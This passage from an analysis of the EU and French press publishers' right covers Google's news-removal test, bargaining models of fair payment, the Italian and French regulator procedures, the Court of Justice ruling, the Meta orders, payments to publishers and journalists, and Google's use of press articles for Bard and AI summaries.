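Press Gazette also sees the result as a sign of market power, because a dominant firm can make its product worse without losing money. On this view, users who missed their newspapers stayed because they had no search engine they liked better. The test then measures what press content is worth to Google while it holds about 90 percent of the market. Removing the same content might have cost Google more if it had faced a stronger rival.

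### Why France was left out

Google had planned to include France in the test, but the magazine publishers' union SEPM asked the Paris commercial court to block this. On 13 November 2024, the day before the test began elsewhere, the court ordered Google not to proceed, according to The Jakarta Post's *France court orders Google to halt new news search scheme* (2024). Newstalk ZB's *French court orders Google to halt news search scheme* adds that each of three Google companies risked a fine of 300,000 euros for disobeying. Google said it was surprised, since regulators and publishers had asked for more information on the effect of showing news. The court suspended the test in a further ruling on 20 February, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Paris court suspends Google test limiting users’ news access*.

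SEPM had good reason to object, since Google had committed to keep displaying publishers' content during talks. But because of the court's order, there is no direct measurement for France, which has the most detailed dispute over indirect revenue. The test did not cover Germany either. Press Gazette estimates that France and Germany make up about 43 percent of the EU's digital advertising market, compared with 35 percent for the eight countries in the test.

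The findings from the eight other countries probably apply at least roughly to France, since the effect on search revenue was indistinguishable from zero in all of them. A French test could still have shown a larger loss, for example if French users care more about their own newspapers, but nothing in these results suggests a loss large enough to support the publishers' estimates.

### Losing one publisher or losing them all

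Even a perfect removal test would not settle how much a single publisher can ask for. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a platform carries 100 similar newspapers. If one leaves, its readers find the same stories in the other 99, and the platform loses 10,000 euros a year. If all 100 leave, the platform loses 30 million euros a year.

When each newspaper negotiates alone, the platform has no reason to pay any of them more than 10,000 euros, which adds up to 1 million for all of them. If they negotiate as a group and can credibly threaten to leave together, they can ask for up to 30 million. The articles and the readers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the publishers bargain.

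Google's test is closer to the second case, because it removed the whole European press at once. It therefore did not measure the value of Le Monde or El País alone, which would be smaller still. The Spanish closure also affected all publishers at once, unlike the loss of previews in Germany in 2014. Press Gazette concludes that no single publisher has any leverage.

The calculation also depends on what the payment is for. French law bases payment on what Google earns from using press content, while the removal test measures what Google would lose without it. If three of the ten results on a page come from newspapers, Google's own formula credits them with €0.30 of every euro the page earns. If Google removed them, three other results would take their places and the page might still earn the full euro. Publishers can rely on the wording of the law to defend the €0.30. But when the two sides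 negotiate the percentage, Google can point to how little it risks if they fail to agree.

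## Can a regulator impose negotiations and set the price?

If negotiations fail, Google keeps almost all its users and revenue, while the publisher loses readers. A regulator can decide what happens when the two sides fail to agree, though it cannot make an article worth more to either of them. Italy has used that power since 2021, and the Court of Justice of the European Union approved most of the Italian system in May 2026. France passed a similar law that November.

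### Why the fallback decides the price

Suppose displaying a publisher's content is worth G to a platform, and the readers this brings are worth T to the publisher. If they agree on a price p, the platform gains G − p and the publisher gains T + p. If they don't agree, the platform stops displaying the content and neither gains anything. In Nash's bargaining theory, two equally skilled parties gain equally from a deal, so G − p equals T + p and the price is (G − T)/2.

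That price is negative whenever T exceeds G, so the publisher would have to pay the platform. In practice, publishers grant a free licence, as German publishers did for Google in 2014 and French publishers did in 2019. Most of the French publishers also let Google show longer extracts than before, which may have been a payment in kind.

A regulator can forbid the platform from reducing a publisher's visibility during the talks. The publisher then no longer risks losing T, but the platform also keeps G without paying. A deal creates no further gain to share, and the platform is better off continuing the talks than paying any price above zero. Freezing visibility therefore raises a negative price to zero but no higher.

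If a third party can set a price R when talks fail, the platform expects G − R and the publisher expects T + R. Neither will accept less, so they should settle at about R. The table shows the three cases with invented figures, where G is 4 million euros a year and T is 10 million.

| What happens if talks fail | Platform's gain without a deal | Publisher's gain without a deal | Price they would agree on |
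|---|---|---|---|
| The platform stops displaying the content | 0 | 0 | −€3 million, in practice a free licence |
| Display continues unpaid | €4 million | €10 million | 0 |
| A third party sets a price of €2 million | €2 million | €12 million | €2 million |

A freeze can hurt a publisher whose content is worth more to the platform than the traffic is to the publisher. If the content were worth 10 million to the platform (G) and the traffic 4 million to the publisher (T), the publisher could get 3 million by threatening to withdraw, but nothing if it let the platform display its content unpaid during talks that never ended. Such a publisher needs the power to refuse permission more than it needs protection from losing visibility.

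### The Italian procedure

Italy added the press publishers' right to its copyright act as Article 43-bis in November 2021. Platforms must negotiate with publishers and supply the data needed to calculate what the act calls fair compensation. They must not reduce the visibility of the publisher's content in search results during talks. If the two sides do not agree within a month of the request for talks, either may turn to AGCOM. AGCOM can also fine a platform up to 1 percent of its annual turnover for withholding data.

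AGCOM set its criteria for the payment in Resolution 3/23/CONS of 19 January 2023, after a public consultation. As Di Giorgi notes, the figure AGCOM calculates from these criteria does not legally bind the parties and serves as a benchmark for their talks. If the platform rejects it, the publisher still needs a contract or a court judgment to collect the money. If both sides see an even chance that a court would uphold a figure of 2 million euros, that figure is worth about 1 million in the talks, before legal costs.

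AGCOM's formula can also produce a price of zero, as the freeze alone would have done, because it deducts the value of the traffic a publisher receives. The Italian system therefore most helps publishers whose content earns the platform more than that traffic is worth.

### What the Court of Justice allowed

Meta asked the regional administrative court of Lazio to annul AGCOM's resolution, arguing that the Italian rules went beyond the directive and restricted Meta's freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The Italian court referred the question to the Court of Justice. The Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its more important cases, ruled on 12 May 2026 in Case C-797/23.

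According to Rosati, the Court treated Article 15 as full harmonisation of the right itself, so a state may not redefine what publishers can authorise or forbid. States may still choose detailed rules for implementing the right, provided the rules serve the directive's aims, such as making it easier for publishers to license their work. Italy may therefore have a regulator supervise how publishers and platforms reach a price, as long as publishers can still refuse permission.

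The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the duties to negotiate and supply data because they help make the talks fair. It accepted the ban on reducing visibility because a platform could otherwise put pressure on publishers and conceal the economic value of their content. If a platform displays fewer articles during the talks, it earns less from those articles and can then argue that payment should be based on the lower revenue.

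The Court acknowledged that these duties, together with AGCOM's power to impose penalties, limit the platforms' freedom to conduct a business. It considered the limit justified by two aims of EU law, a fair market for copyright and the recovery of publishers' investments. It also found that the Italian rules struck a fair balance between the platforms' freedom and the right to intellectual property and the freedom and pluralism of the media. It did not regard a maximum fine of 1 percent of turnover as an unreasonable burden.

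The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves the national court to decide the dispute. The Lazio court must check that Italian publishers really can refuse permission or grant it for free, and that platforms owe nothing for content they don't use. It also makes the final decision on whether the limits on Meta's freedom are proportionate. Rosati adds that the Lazio court must read the Italian law in line with these conditions if the wording allows, and thinks the Italian system is "not necessarily" safe.

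A platform's duties to supply data and maintain visibility also apply only if it uses press content or intends to. A platform might remove a newspaper's articles on the day the newspaper asks for talks, then argue that it no longer uses them. The Court protected visibility to prevent this kind of pressure, but its condition about use could give the platform a defence.

Rosati also points to articles that users post on social networks. The Court left open whether the platform itself uses those articles, a question Rosati compares to the Court's 2021 YouTube case. There the Court held that a video platform does not in principle infringe copyright through its users' uploads unless it does more than provide the platform. If the same reasoning applied to the press publishers' right, much of what publishers want Meta to pay for could fall outside the right.

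### The orders against Meta

Meta had paid French publishers before. It signed a framework agreement with the publishers' alliance APIG in December 2021 and another with the collecting society DVP in June 2024. The APIG agreement ran until 31 January 2025 and the DVP agreement until the end of 2024. Blocman (2026), in *Related rights for newspaper publishers*, describes these agreements as the background to the dispute.

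Meta then offered far less. Laugier, citing press reports, says the amount fell from about 20 million euros to about 4 million, and links the drop to Meta's closure of its Facebook News service. APIG and DVP could not agree with Meta on a new price or on which uses the right covers. They have received no payment since early 2025, but Meta has continued to distribute their members' content, so it still benefits from the content and the publishers still get the traffic. This is the second case in the table, and it arose without any order to maintain visibility.

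DVP complained to the Autorité on 16 July 2025, and APIG did so on 16 September. The Autorité ordered interim measures on 8 July 2026, in Decisions 26-MC-01 and 26-MC-02. It took almost a year to act on DVP's complaint, compared with less than five months for the first complaint against Google.

The Autorité de la concurrence found that Meta was likely dominant in personal social networking, because Facebook has far more users than any competitor and Meta's platforms meet an unusually wide range of needs. It considered that Meta had probably abused that position by imposing unfair terms, since it insisted on one method of calculation and took a narrow view of which content counts. In its view, Meta had probably also abused its position by circumventing the 2019 law, since it refused to provide information or provided it late and inadequately.

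Until the Autorité decides the main case, Meta must:

- negotiate in good faith on transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria;
- supply the information that the talks require within 15 days;
- leave the display of APIG and DVP members' content unchanged on all its services during the talks;
- report regularly to the Autorité on its compliance.

The Paris Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals in late October, according to the AFP report in Blick, *La France adopte une loi pour que Google et Meta paient* (2026).

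The orders to Meta closely follow those the Autorité gave Google in 2020, and they also give nobody the power to set a price if the talks fail again. Meta risks a fine if it disobeys. The Autorité fined Google 500 million euros 15 months after its interim order, but none of that money went to publishers.

The Autorité's orders do not settle Meta's argument that the right matters only for Facebook, not for Instagram, Threads or WhatsApp, because the directive exempts links and short extracts. Other social networks stress that their users, not the companies, share the articles. Laugier replies that the French law makes no such distinction. But Advocate General Szpunar's November opinion on the Belgian law would exclude articles that newspapers post on Facebook themselves. If the Court of Justice agrees, Meta would not have to pay for some of the content it left out of its offer.

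### The French law of November 2026

Publishers also have disputes with Microsoft and X, which have much smaller positions in search and social networking than Google and Meta. Unlike the Autorité, a sector regulator can apply the same duties to every platform, whatever its market share.

French politicians considered milder solutions first. The États généraux de l'information, a national inquiry into the future of news, proposed that the Autorité and the culture ministry oversee mediation if a publisher and a platform had not agreed after a year. In October 2024 a Senate committee approved a plan for the Autorité to support the talks. A bill by the deputy Erwan Balanant went further, and in 2025 an amendment in the Assemblée nationale gave Arcom, the media and digital regulator, the power to define the criteria for payment. The explanatory note cited the Italian law as the amendment's model.

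Arcom was formed in 2022 when the broadcasting regulator merged with the agency against online piracy, and it coordinates French supervision of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Laugier supported the choice because the Autorité is a general competition authority, not a sector regulator.

The National Assembly passed the bill in March 2026, and the Senate passed an amended version on 16 June. Three days later France notified it to the European Commission and had to wait until 22 September before adopting it, as Satellifacts' *PPL Droits voisins* (2026) reported. Germany had lost its own press publishers' right in 2019 because it had skipped this notification. A joint committee of both chambers agreed on the final wording on 4 November. The Assembly approved it by 59 votes to 0 on 12 November, according to The Media Leader FR's *Droits voisins, l'Assemblée renforce les pouvoirs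 de l'Arcom* (2026), and the Senate gave final approval a week later. The law appeared in the Journal officiel, France's official gazette, on 27 November.

According to Boero's *Droits voisins* (2026), the law as adopted lets Arcom demand data, impose sanctions and set the payment. The June version of the Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à renforcer l'effectivité des droits voisins* (2026) sets out the procedure in detail, though the joint committee may have altered some of its terms.

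| Step | Rule in the Senate's June version |
|---|---|
| Platform supplies data | Within 30 days of a publisher's request, then updated yearly |
| Arcom rules on a complaint about data | Within two months |
| Publisher and platform negotiate | Three months from the request for talks |
| Arcom chooses or sets the price | Within two months of either side's referral |
| Appeal against the price | To the Paris Court of Appeal, normally without suspending payment |
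| Appeal against data orders and fines | To the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court |

If everyone keeps to the deadlines, a publisher gets a price about five months after asking for talks. German publishers have been waiting for one since 2022. But the data may arrive too late for the talks. If the platform ignores the request for data, 30 days pass, and Arcom can then take two more months to order disclosure. By then the three months of talks are over. The publisher can still ask Arcom to set a price, because Arcom can demand information from both sides and the platform cannot withhold it as a business secret.

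When Arcom receives a price dispute, it decides which side's proposal complies with the criteria of the 2019 law. It sets its own figure only if neither proposal complies or neither side has made one. Arcom would define how the criteria apply after consulting platforms, publishers and news agencies. Unlike AGCOM's formula, the law contains no deduction for traffic, though platforms will probably ask Arcom to introduce one.

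Arcom can fine a platform up to 1 percent of its worldwide turnover. For Alphabet, that would be about 2.7 billion euros based on its 2022 turnover, more than ten times the fine of March 2024. But the Senate's version requires the fine to be proportionate to the harm done to the publisher that complained, the platform's situation and any repeated breaches, so a fine for withholding data from one regional weekly could be small.

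This fine also applies only to a platform that disobeys an order to supply data. The Senate's version forbids platforms from reducing a publisher's visibility during talks, but gives Arcom no power to fine them for doing so, or for refusing to pay the price Arcom has set. Publishers would have to go to court, or Arcom could refer the conduct to the Autorité, which needs proof that the platform abused a dominant position. A platform that isn't dominant might break those rules with little risk.

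Four members of Arcom would decide on a data order and the other five on any fine, so the members who gave the order would not judge whether the platform had disobeyed it.

Some of the other powers seem to respond to Google's conduct. Google had decided for itself which publishers were eligible, and the Senate's version presumes that titles registered with the official press commission qualify unless someone proves otherwise. Google had also delayed giving information to its monitoring trustee, and Arcom can bring in outside experts and make the platform pay for them, taking into account whether the platform ignored requests or deliberately delayed the setting of a price.

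Arcom may also collect publicly accessible data automatically, even where this requires logging in to an account and the platform's terms of use forbid it. It could then count how often a search engine or social network shows articles from a given newspaper and compare its count with what the platform reports. It could not observe advertising revenue this way, and the content that appears in a few test accounts' personalised feeds may be quite different from what ordinary users see.

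The law's effect depends on money that Parliament has yet to grant. Marc Feuillée, the president of APIG, said that Arcom's resources for the task depend on the 2027 budget, and Laugier asked for more staff and funds. DVP alone negotiates for about 920 publications. If many of them brought separate disputes, a small team could hardly settle each one within two months, and the Senate's version provides no remedy if Arcom misses that deadline. Disputes that DVP or APIG brought for all their members would be easier to manage.

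Laugier and Balanant also want publishers to receive part of any future fines, and Laugier has asked the government to study the idea. The journalists' union SNJ called the bill "remarkably empty" for journalists, whose complaint is mainly with the publishers.

### Where the model is too simple

The simple model assumes that both sides know G and T. A platform can measure G by experiment, as Google did, but publishers cannot. A publisher that overestimates G will turn down offers that are fair under the model. The data duty matters even when a regulator can set the price, partly because publishers who know the figures can judge whether a dispute is worth bringing.

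It also assumes that each publisher negotiates alone. In the earlier invented example of 100 newspapers, losing one costs the platform 10,000 euros a year and losing all costs it 30 million, or 300,000 per newspaper. Suppose a newspaper loses 200,000 euros if it alone gives up its previews, but only 100,000 if all do, because its readers can no longer move to better-displayed rivals. A newspaper that negotiates alone faces a price of (10,000 − 200,000)/2, or minus 95,000 euros, and grants a free licence. If the newspapers negotiate together, they can ask for (300,000 − 100,000)/2, or 100,000 euros each. Collective bargaining can therefore achieve part of what a regulator's price does, without anyone having to set one. Denmark relies on it, but German publishers gave way in 2014 despite having a collecting society.

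A freeze leads to a price of zero only if it lasts and the platform never has to pay for the content it uses during the talks. French publishers can claim payment for past use, which makes delay less attractive to a platform. But the French freeze applies only during the talks, so a publisher that expects to lose its previews afterwards will face the same pressure a few months later.

Google also made offers under the 2020 order, which froze visibility but gave nobody the power to set a price. The model would have predicted offers of zero. The threat of a fine probably explains part of the difference. It has a similar effect to a price set by a third party but is much less precise, because nobody knows in advance which offer will be high enough to avoid a fine. Google's 2022 commitments did include arbitration on price. Publishers had not used it by the time of the second fine, but the option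 may still have improved Google's offers.

The model can also include the cost of the procedure. If the dispute would cost the publisher 500,000 euros and the platform 100,000, and both expect a price of 2 million, the publisher will accept anything above 1.5 million and the platform will pay up to 2.1 million. Splitting the difference gives 1.8 million. The publisher loses 200,000 euros because the procedure would cost it more than the platform would have to spend, even if neither side starts it. Small publishers would lose proportionally more. A cheaper procedure, or one where the platform pays for the experts, therefore raises the price even in talks that never reach Arcom.

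### The case against setting prices

Arcom may have no reliable way to find the right price. It would have to choose an attribution method and a percentage, since the 2019 law specifies neither, and the publishers' estimates differ widely from the results of Google's test. Two months is also too short to repeat an experiment like Google's, which ran for eleven weeks.

Letting a regulator set the price can also discourage serious talks. If both sides expect Arcom to choose a figure halfway between their proposals, the publisher has reason to ask for too much and the platform to offer too little. Some arbitration systems avoid this by making the arbitrator pick one of the two offers. Suppose Arcom thinks 4 million is right, the platform offers 1 million and the publisher asks for 9 million. The platform wins because its offer is closer, but the publisher would have won by asking for 6 million.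 The French rule also favours choosing between the offers, but lets Arcom set its own figure if neither complies with the law. That weakens the incentive to be moderate, but protects a publisher whose proposal is far off because the platform withheld the data.

Freshfields' objection to an enforceable duty to license may be stronger against the French rules than against the Italian ones. AGCOM's figure does not bind the parties, whereas under the Senate's version an appeal does not normally suspend Arcom's price. Szpunar also wrote in his opinion on the Belgian law that neither side can be forced to sign a contract. France can answer that the Court accepted AGCOM's role in determining payment without objecting to price-setting as such, and that setting a price does not force anyone to use or license an article. That answer seems sound as long as publishers can still refuse permission and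 platforms can still stop using the content.

Newspapers also have reason to be cautious, because a state body would decide part of their income, partly on the basis of their contribution to political and general news. Arcom would have to judge that contribution in some cases, and a newspaper that depends on the result may hesitate to criticise Arcom or the politicians who fund it. The right to appeal to a court reduces this danger but does not remove it, and neither does the fact that French newspapers already receive direct state aid.

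A platform's freedom to stop using press content limits the price a regulator can set. In the invented example, if Arcom set a price of 5 million euros for content worth 4 million to the platform, the platform would be better off removing it, and the publisher would lose traffic worth 10 million. Google closed its news service in Spain for a similar reason, and its removal test suggests that dropping the press from search would cost it little.

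Leaving would still harm Google in ways the test did not measure, including bad publicity and probably a new competition case. We don't know how much Google would pay to avoid that harm, and the amount may differ for Meta, which has already closed Facebook News. The Senate's version protects a publisher's visibility only while talks last, so a platform that finds Arcom's price too high could stop displaying the publisher's articles once Arcom has ruled.

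## Who has been paid, and how much?

No one has published a total for what platforms have paid under the press publishers' right. French publishers and platforms keep their contracts confidential. When Laugier assessed the 2019 law for the Senate, the only published receipts were those of the collecting society DVP, which collected 56.3 million euros from 2023 to 2025, including 21.4 million in 2025.

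DVP's 409 members own 919 publications, and DVP says it represents 55 percent of the press publishers' market. If the other 45 percent earned at the same rate, French publishers would have received about 39 million euros in 2025. The true figure is probably higher, because the publishers outside DVP include Le Monde and Le Figaro, which negotiated their own deals, and because Google pays a supplement for general news.

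DVP has paid its members 43.1 million euros since its creation, which leaves at least 13 million collected in the last three years that they have not received. Part of that money probably went to running costs, and part is probably still awaiting distribution.

### What each platform pays

Google told the Senate that it had signed more than 500 agreements on the press publishers' right, with almost 450 publications and 280 publishers and news agencies. Only seven companies had signed under Google's commitments by August 2023. In 2025 Google renewed its agreements with DVP and with APIG, whose 295 publications employ 42 percent of France's professional journalists. It also has an agreement with a news agency federation that covers 77 agencies.

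Google's count is hard to reconcile with DVP's, since DVP alone represents 919 publications. Google may have counted only titles with their own contracts, or many of DVP's titles may receive nothing from Google.

Google did not disclose a sum, but estimated that it contributes about as much to the press each year as the French state does in direct aid. Nobody can check this estimate without seeing the contracts. It may also include payments for other services, such as Showcase.

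Meta has paid APIG and DVP nothing since early 2025, after its offer reportedly fell from about 20 million euros to about 4 million. Laugier gives these figures without saying what period they cover. Balanant, who wrote the 2026 bill, gave the same proportion when he told the Assemblée nationale that Meta's offer was a fifth of what it had agreed in 2021 (*Compte rendu intégral*, 2026).

Balanant also told the deputies that the remaining platforms had paid publishers nothing. X and Microsoft maintain that the directive does not cover social networks. In early 2026 a court ordered X to pay AFP 170,000 euros. AFP had sued to obtain data, so the sum is probably not payment for its articles. About fifty daily newspaper publishers, most of them regional, have sued Microsoft.

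The French government seems to think that even the existing payments need defending. According to *La France au secours des éditeurs de presse devant la justice européenne* (Rees, 2026), the culture ministry has written to the EU Court of Justice in support of what publishers receive from Google, Meta and Microsoft. The mention of Microsoft fits poorly with Balanant's account, unless the ministry meant Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and Balanant meant its social network, LinkedIn.

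The only comparable total comes from Germany, where Google makes an interim payment of about 3.2 million euros a year to the collecting society Corint Media. That is less than a sixth of what DVP collected in France in 2025. The comparison overstates the gap, because DVP's figure covers all platforms and Google pays many German publishers under separate contracts. But Germany also has the larger press market, so its total might be expected to be higher than France's.

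### Where the fines went

Google's fines of 500 and 250 million euros went to the French state. Laugier pointed out that the press received none of it, according to an AFP report in Blick on 19 November 2026. DVP would need 35 years to collect as much at its 2025 rate.

Publishers who want compensation for anything beyond unpaid use of their articles would have to sue for damages and prove the abuse themselves, because the Autorité never ruled on it.

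A damages lawsuit can bring in more than the press publishers' right has. In June 2026 a Paris court ordered Google to pay damages to four media groups in a separate dispute over its conduct in online advertising. Jornal Económico's *Google condenada a indemnizar vários meios de comunicação franceses em 126 milhões* (2026) lists 61 million euros for the magazine publisher Prisma Media, 27.5 million for the video platform Dailymotion, 26 million for Le Figaro and 11.5 million for the publisher of Les Echos and Le Parisien. The three press groups won 98.5 million in total, about 1.7 times what DVP collected for all its members in three years.

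Telecompaper's *French media groups win EUR 126 mln in payments from Google* reports that the four groups had asked for 570 million euros and that Google had not yet decided whether to appeal. Few small publishers could afford a case that large.

French legislators have looked for ways to redirect some of the money from future fines, but not past ones. The national inquiry into the future of news suggested using Arcom's fines to pay for a mediator between publishers and platforms. Laugier and Balanant would rather give part of the money to publishers and news agencies. Laugier did not specify how, asking only that the proceeds reach them "one way or another".

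If the fines went to whoever had complained, publishers would have a reason to pursue breaches, but those with good lawyers would gain most. Spreading them across the whole press would resemble a state subsidy whose size depended on how often platforms broke the law. As things stand, Arcom's fines will also go to the general budget, which is one reason Laugier wanted Arcom to be able to charge platforms for its experts.

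### The journalists' share

The share of the money that publishers owe to journalists and other authors does not count as wages. The employer and the journalists' representatives negotiate the percentage. If they fail to agree, either can go to a commission that the 2019 law created for such disputes.

The commission has awarded journalists 18 percent at the regional newspaper group Ebra and at the free daily 20 Minutes, and 25 percent at the regional daily Sud-Ouest. Le Monde and its journalists agreed on 25 percent in 2024 without a ruling.

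In 2025 a National Assembly committee adopted a proposal by the Green deputy Sophie Taillé-Polian to add a legal minimum of 25 percent to Balanant's bill. The full Assembly removed the minimum on 26 March 2026 by 80 votes to 29.

Balanant argued that some titles could not afford 25 percent and that others already paid their journalists good salaries. He also passed on a warning from journalists and unions that fixed percentages could gradually replace wages. Stéphane Lenormand, a deputy from the centrist LIOT group, objected that the bill did not define which income the 25 percent floor applied to. The government had made its support for the bill partly conditional on removing the floor.

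Taillé-Polian replied that publishers often appeal against the commission's rulings, which delays payment for years, and that journalists' representatives accept less than they think fair to avoid the wait. Publishers had described their own talks with Google similarly. Taillé-Polian conceded that a single rate would not suit every newspaper and proposed minimums that vary with a company's finances. Balanant promised to work with the culture ministry to improve the commission.

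For most titles, though, the percentage matters less than the sum it applies to. DVP's receipts for 2025 average at most 23,000 euros per publication. If a title with ten journalists received that amount, each would get about 410 euros a year from an 18 percent share and about 575 euros from a 25 percent share.

The journalists' union SNJ told AFP that many professional journalists had still received nothing seven years after the law took effect, and it blames the publishers. Taillé-Polian said that photographers and writers without journalist status fare even worse, because in some sectors nobody has opened the negotiations that would set their share.

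Journalists' representatives have also been bargaining without knowing how much their employers receive. The new law obliges publishers to tell them. In a statement, *Droits voisins de la presse* (Bernes, 2026), the authors' society LaScam welcomes this and promises to watch how publishers apply it. LaScam has already signed an agreement with the public broadcaster France Télévisions on the share due to its journalists.

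### Secret contracts and small publishers

The new duty covers only what a publisher tells its own journalists' representatives. Taillé-Polian also wanted more openness about the deals themselves, and in the Senate Monique de Marco asked whether publishers and platforms could at least report the amounts to the Autorité. Balanant objected that making a publisher's terms with one platform public could hurt its talks with the others. The culture minister agreed, and the Assembly rejected Taillé-Polian's amendment.

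Balanant's concern is reasonable for a publisher that has accepted a low price from Google and hopes for a better one from Microsoft. But secrecy helps Google more than it helps most publishers. Google knows the terms of all its contracts, while each publisher knows only its own and may never find out that it got a poor deal. Laugier acknowledged that publishers themselves want to keep their receipts secret, perhaps because some believe they have done better than their rivals.

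Because of this secrecy, there are no reliable figures for what small publishers have received. The DVP average could hide very large differences between titles. To illustrate with invented shares, if a tenth of its titles had taken 70 percent of the money in 2025, those 92 titles would have received about 163,000 euros each and the other 827 less than 8,000 each.

Until its 2024 settlement, Google refused to pay shares of less than 100 euros, which suggests that some titles were owed very little under its formula.

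Lenormand told the Assembly that local papers and independent titles lack the staff and legal resources for long negotiations. Joining a society such as DVP is the obvious remedy, and the number of publications it represents grew by 36 percent in two years. Laugier recalled that many publishers had at first negotiated alone, thinking they had found a lucrative source of income, and that results improved once their professional organisations spoke for them.

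### Has the right worked?

Google offered publishers nothing in 2019 but now has hundreds of contracts with them, some of which it has renewed. Balanant, who criticised the platforms sharply, saw a "positive dynamic" in this. Maxime Michelet, a deputy from the right-wing UDR group, reminded the Assembly that the existing law had already produced agreements and penalties.

In France, Google began making publishers offers for their extracts only after the Autorité ordered it to negotiate. This does not fit the argument in *Google paie 400 titres de presse et augmente les liens* (Lecaussin, 2026), an opinion piece, that Google's voluntary licences for AI uses, which cover more than 400 publications worldwide, are worth more than fifteen years of litigation.

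Complaints still seem to have an effect. In August 2026, after nearly 300 French titles had gone back to the Autorité, Google announced that it had changed how it pays the press (Journal du Net, *Google annonce avoir modifié sa méthode de rémunération de la presse*, 2026).

Critics reply that the money came late and is too little. De Marco told her Senate colleagues that a National Assembly report in 2022, three years after the law, found that few publishers or agencies were receiving anything. Another senator, Pierre-Antoine Levi, called DVP's 56 million euros derisory compared with the value that platforms take from the press. The table sets DVP's receipts for 2025 alongside other sums.

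| Sum | Amount | Multiple of DVP's 2025 receipts |
|---|---|---|
| DVP's receipts in 2025 | €21.4 million | 1 |
| All French publishers in 2025, if paid at DVP's rate | about €39 million | 1.8 |
| Press advertising revenue lost in 2025 alone | about €110 million | 5 |
| Google's two fines | €750 million | 35 |
| Fall in yearly press advertising revenue, 2012 to 2025 | €1.5 billion | 70 |

French press advertising revenue had fallen to 1.6 billion euros by 2025, and Laugier cites a forecast of 1.2 billion for 2030. Payments on the present scale cannot make up for that decline. But the decline is a poor measure of what platforms owe, because advertisers moved online for many reasons unrelated to newspaper extracts, and the right entitles publishers to payment only for the use of their articles. Google's removal test suggests that a small payment could be fair, at least if fairness depends on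 what Google would lose without press content.

A third group of critics cares more about who gets the money. Taillé-Polian accused the platforms of negotiating piecemeal, mainly with the largest titles. Google's formula also favours big sites, since it divides most of the money by search traffic. A payment for use will always go mostly to the publishers whose work platforms use most. That isn't unfair in itself, but it makes the right a weak way to support local papers.

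Some of these critics also fear that the payments tie newspapers more closely to the platforms. The left-wing deputy Anne Stambach-Terrenoir told the Assembly that newspapers that fund free articles with advertising depend entirely on the visibility that platforms give them. Michelet estimated that 10 to 30 percent of news sites' traffic comes from search engines and social networks, and saw this as a reason to avoid escalating the conflict.

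Publishers depended on that traffic before the right existed. The payments equal about 1 to 3 percent of the press's advertising revenue, which is probably too little to make most publishers depend on them too. But Laugier told the Senate committee that some publishers need this income to survive. Those publishers are the most exposed if a platform decides, as Meta did, not to renew its contract on the old terms.

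## What changed when press content was used for AI?

Google used French publishers' articles for its chatbot, Bard, while the publishers were negotiating payment for the use of the same articles in search results. It launched Bard in France on 13 July 2023, almost a year after its commitments to the Autorité took effect, and renamed it Gemini in February 2024. Two of the breaches for which the Autorité fined Google in March 2024 involved Bard.

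### How Bard used the press

According to the Autorité de la concurrence, Google told investigators that Bard works in five stages. Before any user typed a question, Google collected text, trained a language model called PaLM 2 on it, and adjusted the model's tone and choice of words for conversation. When someone asks about the news, Bard queries Google's search engine and bases its answer on what it finds, a step known as grounding. Bard then drafts several answers, and a filter called the recitation checker removes any draft that contains recognisable text from press sites.

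Google acknowledged that some of PaLM 2's training data came from press sites. The investigators asked whether any were French, but Google did not answer. They also asked Bard about the day's news, and it summarised recent stories and listed French and foreign news outlets among its sources. APIG submitted screenshots of answers that included press headlines. So even if the filter worked as Google described, it let summaries of press articles through.

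Google had not told publishers about any of this. The collecting society DVP thought it "likely" that Bard used its members' articles but could not be sure. APIG was convinced only because it had tested the chatbot itself. Google was also collecting press content for PaLM 2 while it discussed its commitments with the Autorité, and did not mention it. The Autorité therefore accepted a five-year framework for paying the press without knowing that Google had found a new use for press content.

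The Autorité found that this silence breached Google's duty to negotiate transparently. It left open whether the press publishers' right covers AI services. Google should have told publishers about the use either way, because they were negotiating over what their content was worth to Google.

The other breach concerned how publishers could refuse to let Bard use their articles. A website can give crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines, instructions in a file called robots.txt. Before 28 September 2023, a publisher could keep its articles out of Bard only by telling Google's crawler to stay away, which also removed them from Search, Discover and Google News. The publisher would then have lost the displays for which it was seeking payment. Humanoid told the investigators that it knew of no way to allow one use and refuse the other, and Konbini said that Google had never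 raised Bard in their talks. The Autorité concluded that Google had tied the negotiations to a separate service, which Google's sixth commitment forbade.

### What Google-Extended covers

Google responded with Google-Extended, a label that site owners can add to robots.txt to tell Google not to use their pages for Bard. Google still crawls those pages for its search engine. It told the investigators that it respects the label in both training and grounding, and that using the label does not affect a site's place in search results.

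The opt-out label affects only future training. Google said it could not remove a site's articles from PaLM 2, because the model does not contain a copy of its training data. Even a publisher that opted out on the first day therefore could not undo its contribution to the model.

It is also unclear how well the label worked at first. On 10 October 2023, the investigators asked Bard for the main news on TF1, a French broadcaster that had opted out both of its sites. Bard gave a detailed answer and named the two sites as its source. The test came only twelve days after the label's launch, so Google may still have been using older copies of the pages, but the Autorité called the system's effectiveness unsatisfactory at that date.

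Google-Extended does not cover AI summaries in Google's search engine. These appear in AI Overviews, short texts that a model writes and Google places above the ordinary links, and in AI Mode, where users converse with the search engine. Google treats both as part of Search. When it brought AI Overviews to several EU countries in 2025, Google told site owners in its guidance to rely on the controls for ordinary results if they wanted to limit the use of their pages. These controls include the tags it had offered French publishers in 2019. A newspaper that sets its text preview to zero keeps its text out of the summary, but its ordinary link also loses its preview.

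Publishers gained a separate way to refuse the chatbot, but their choice about AI summaries in Search was similar to the one they faced in 2019.

### Training and answering

EU law treats training a model and answering a question as different acts. Training copies huge numbers of articles once, and the model then works without them. Grounding an answer means retrieving a few current articles each time a user asks a question.

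AI training falls mainly under the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the 2019 directive. The exception covers commercial uses, but only of works that the developer can lawfully access. Publishers can opt out, and for online content the opt-out should be machine-readable. A newspaper that has not opted out cannot use Article 15 to object to this copying.

The exception covers copying but not making a work available to the public. The provider of a chatbot that shows users an article's text therefore needs another justification, and may need the publisher's permission under Article 15.

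| | Training a model | Answering with retrieved articles |
|---|---|---|
| When copying happens | Before anyone uses the model | When a user asks a question |
| Main rule | Text and data mining exception | Press publishers' right, Article 15 |
| Starting position | Allowed unless the publisher opts out | Permission needed if the answer uses protected content |
| Evidence | Training data that only the provider holds | Answers that users can see, though each may differ |

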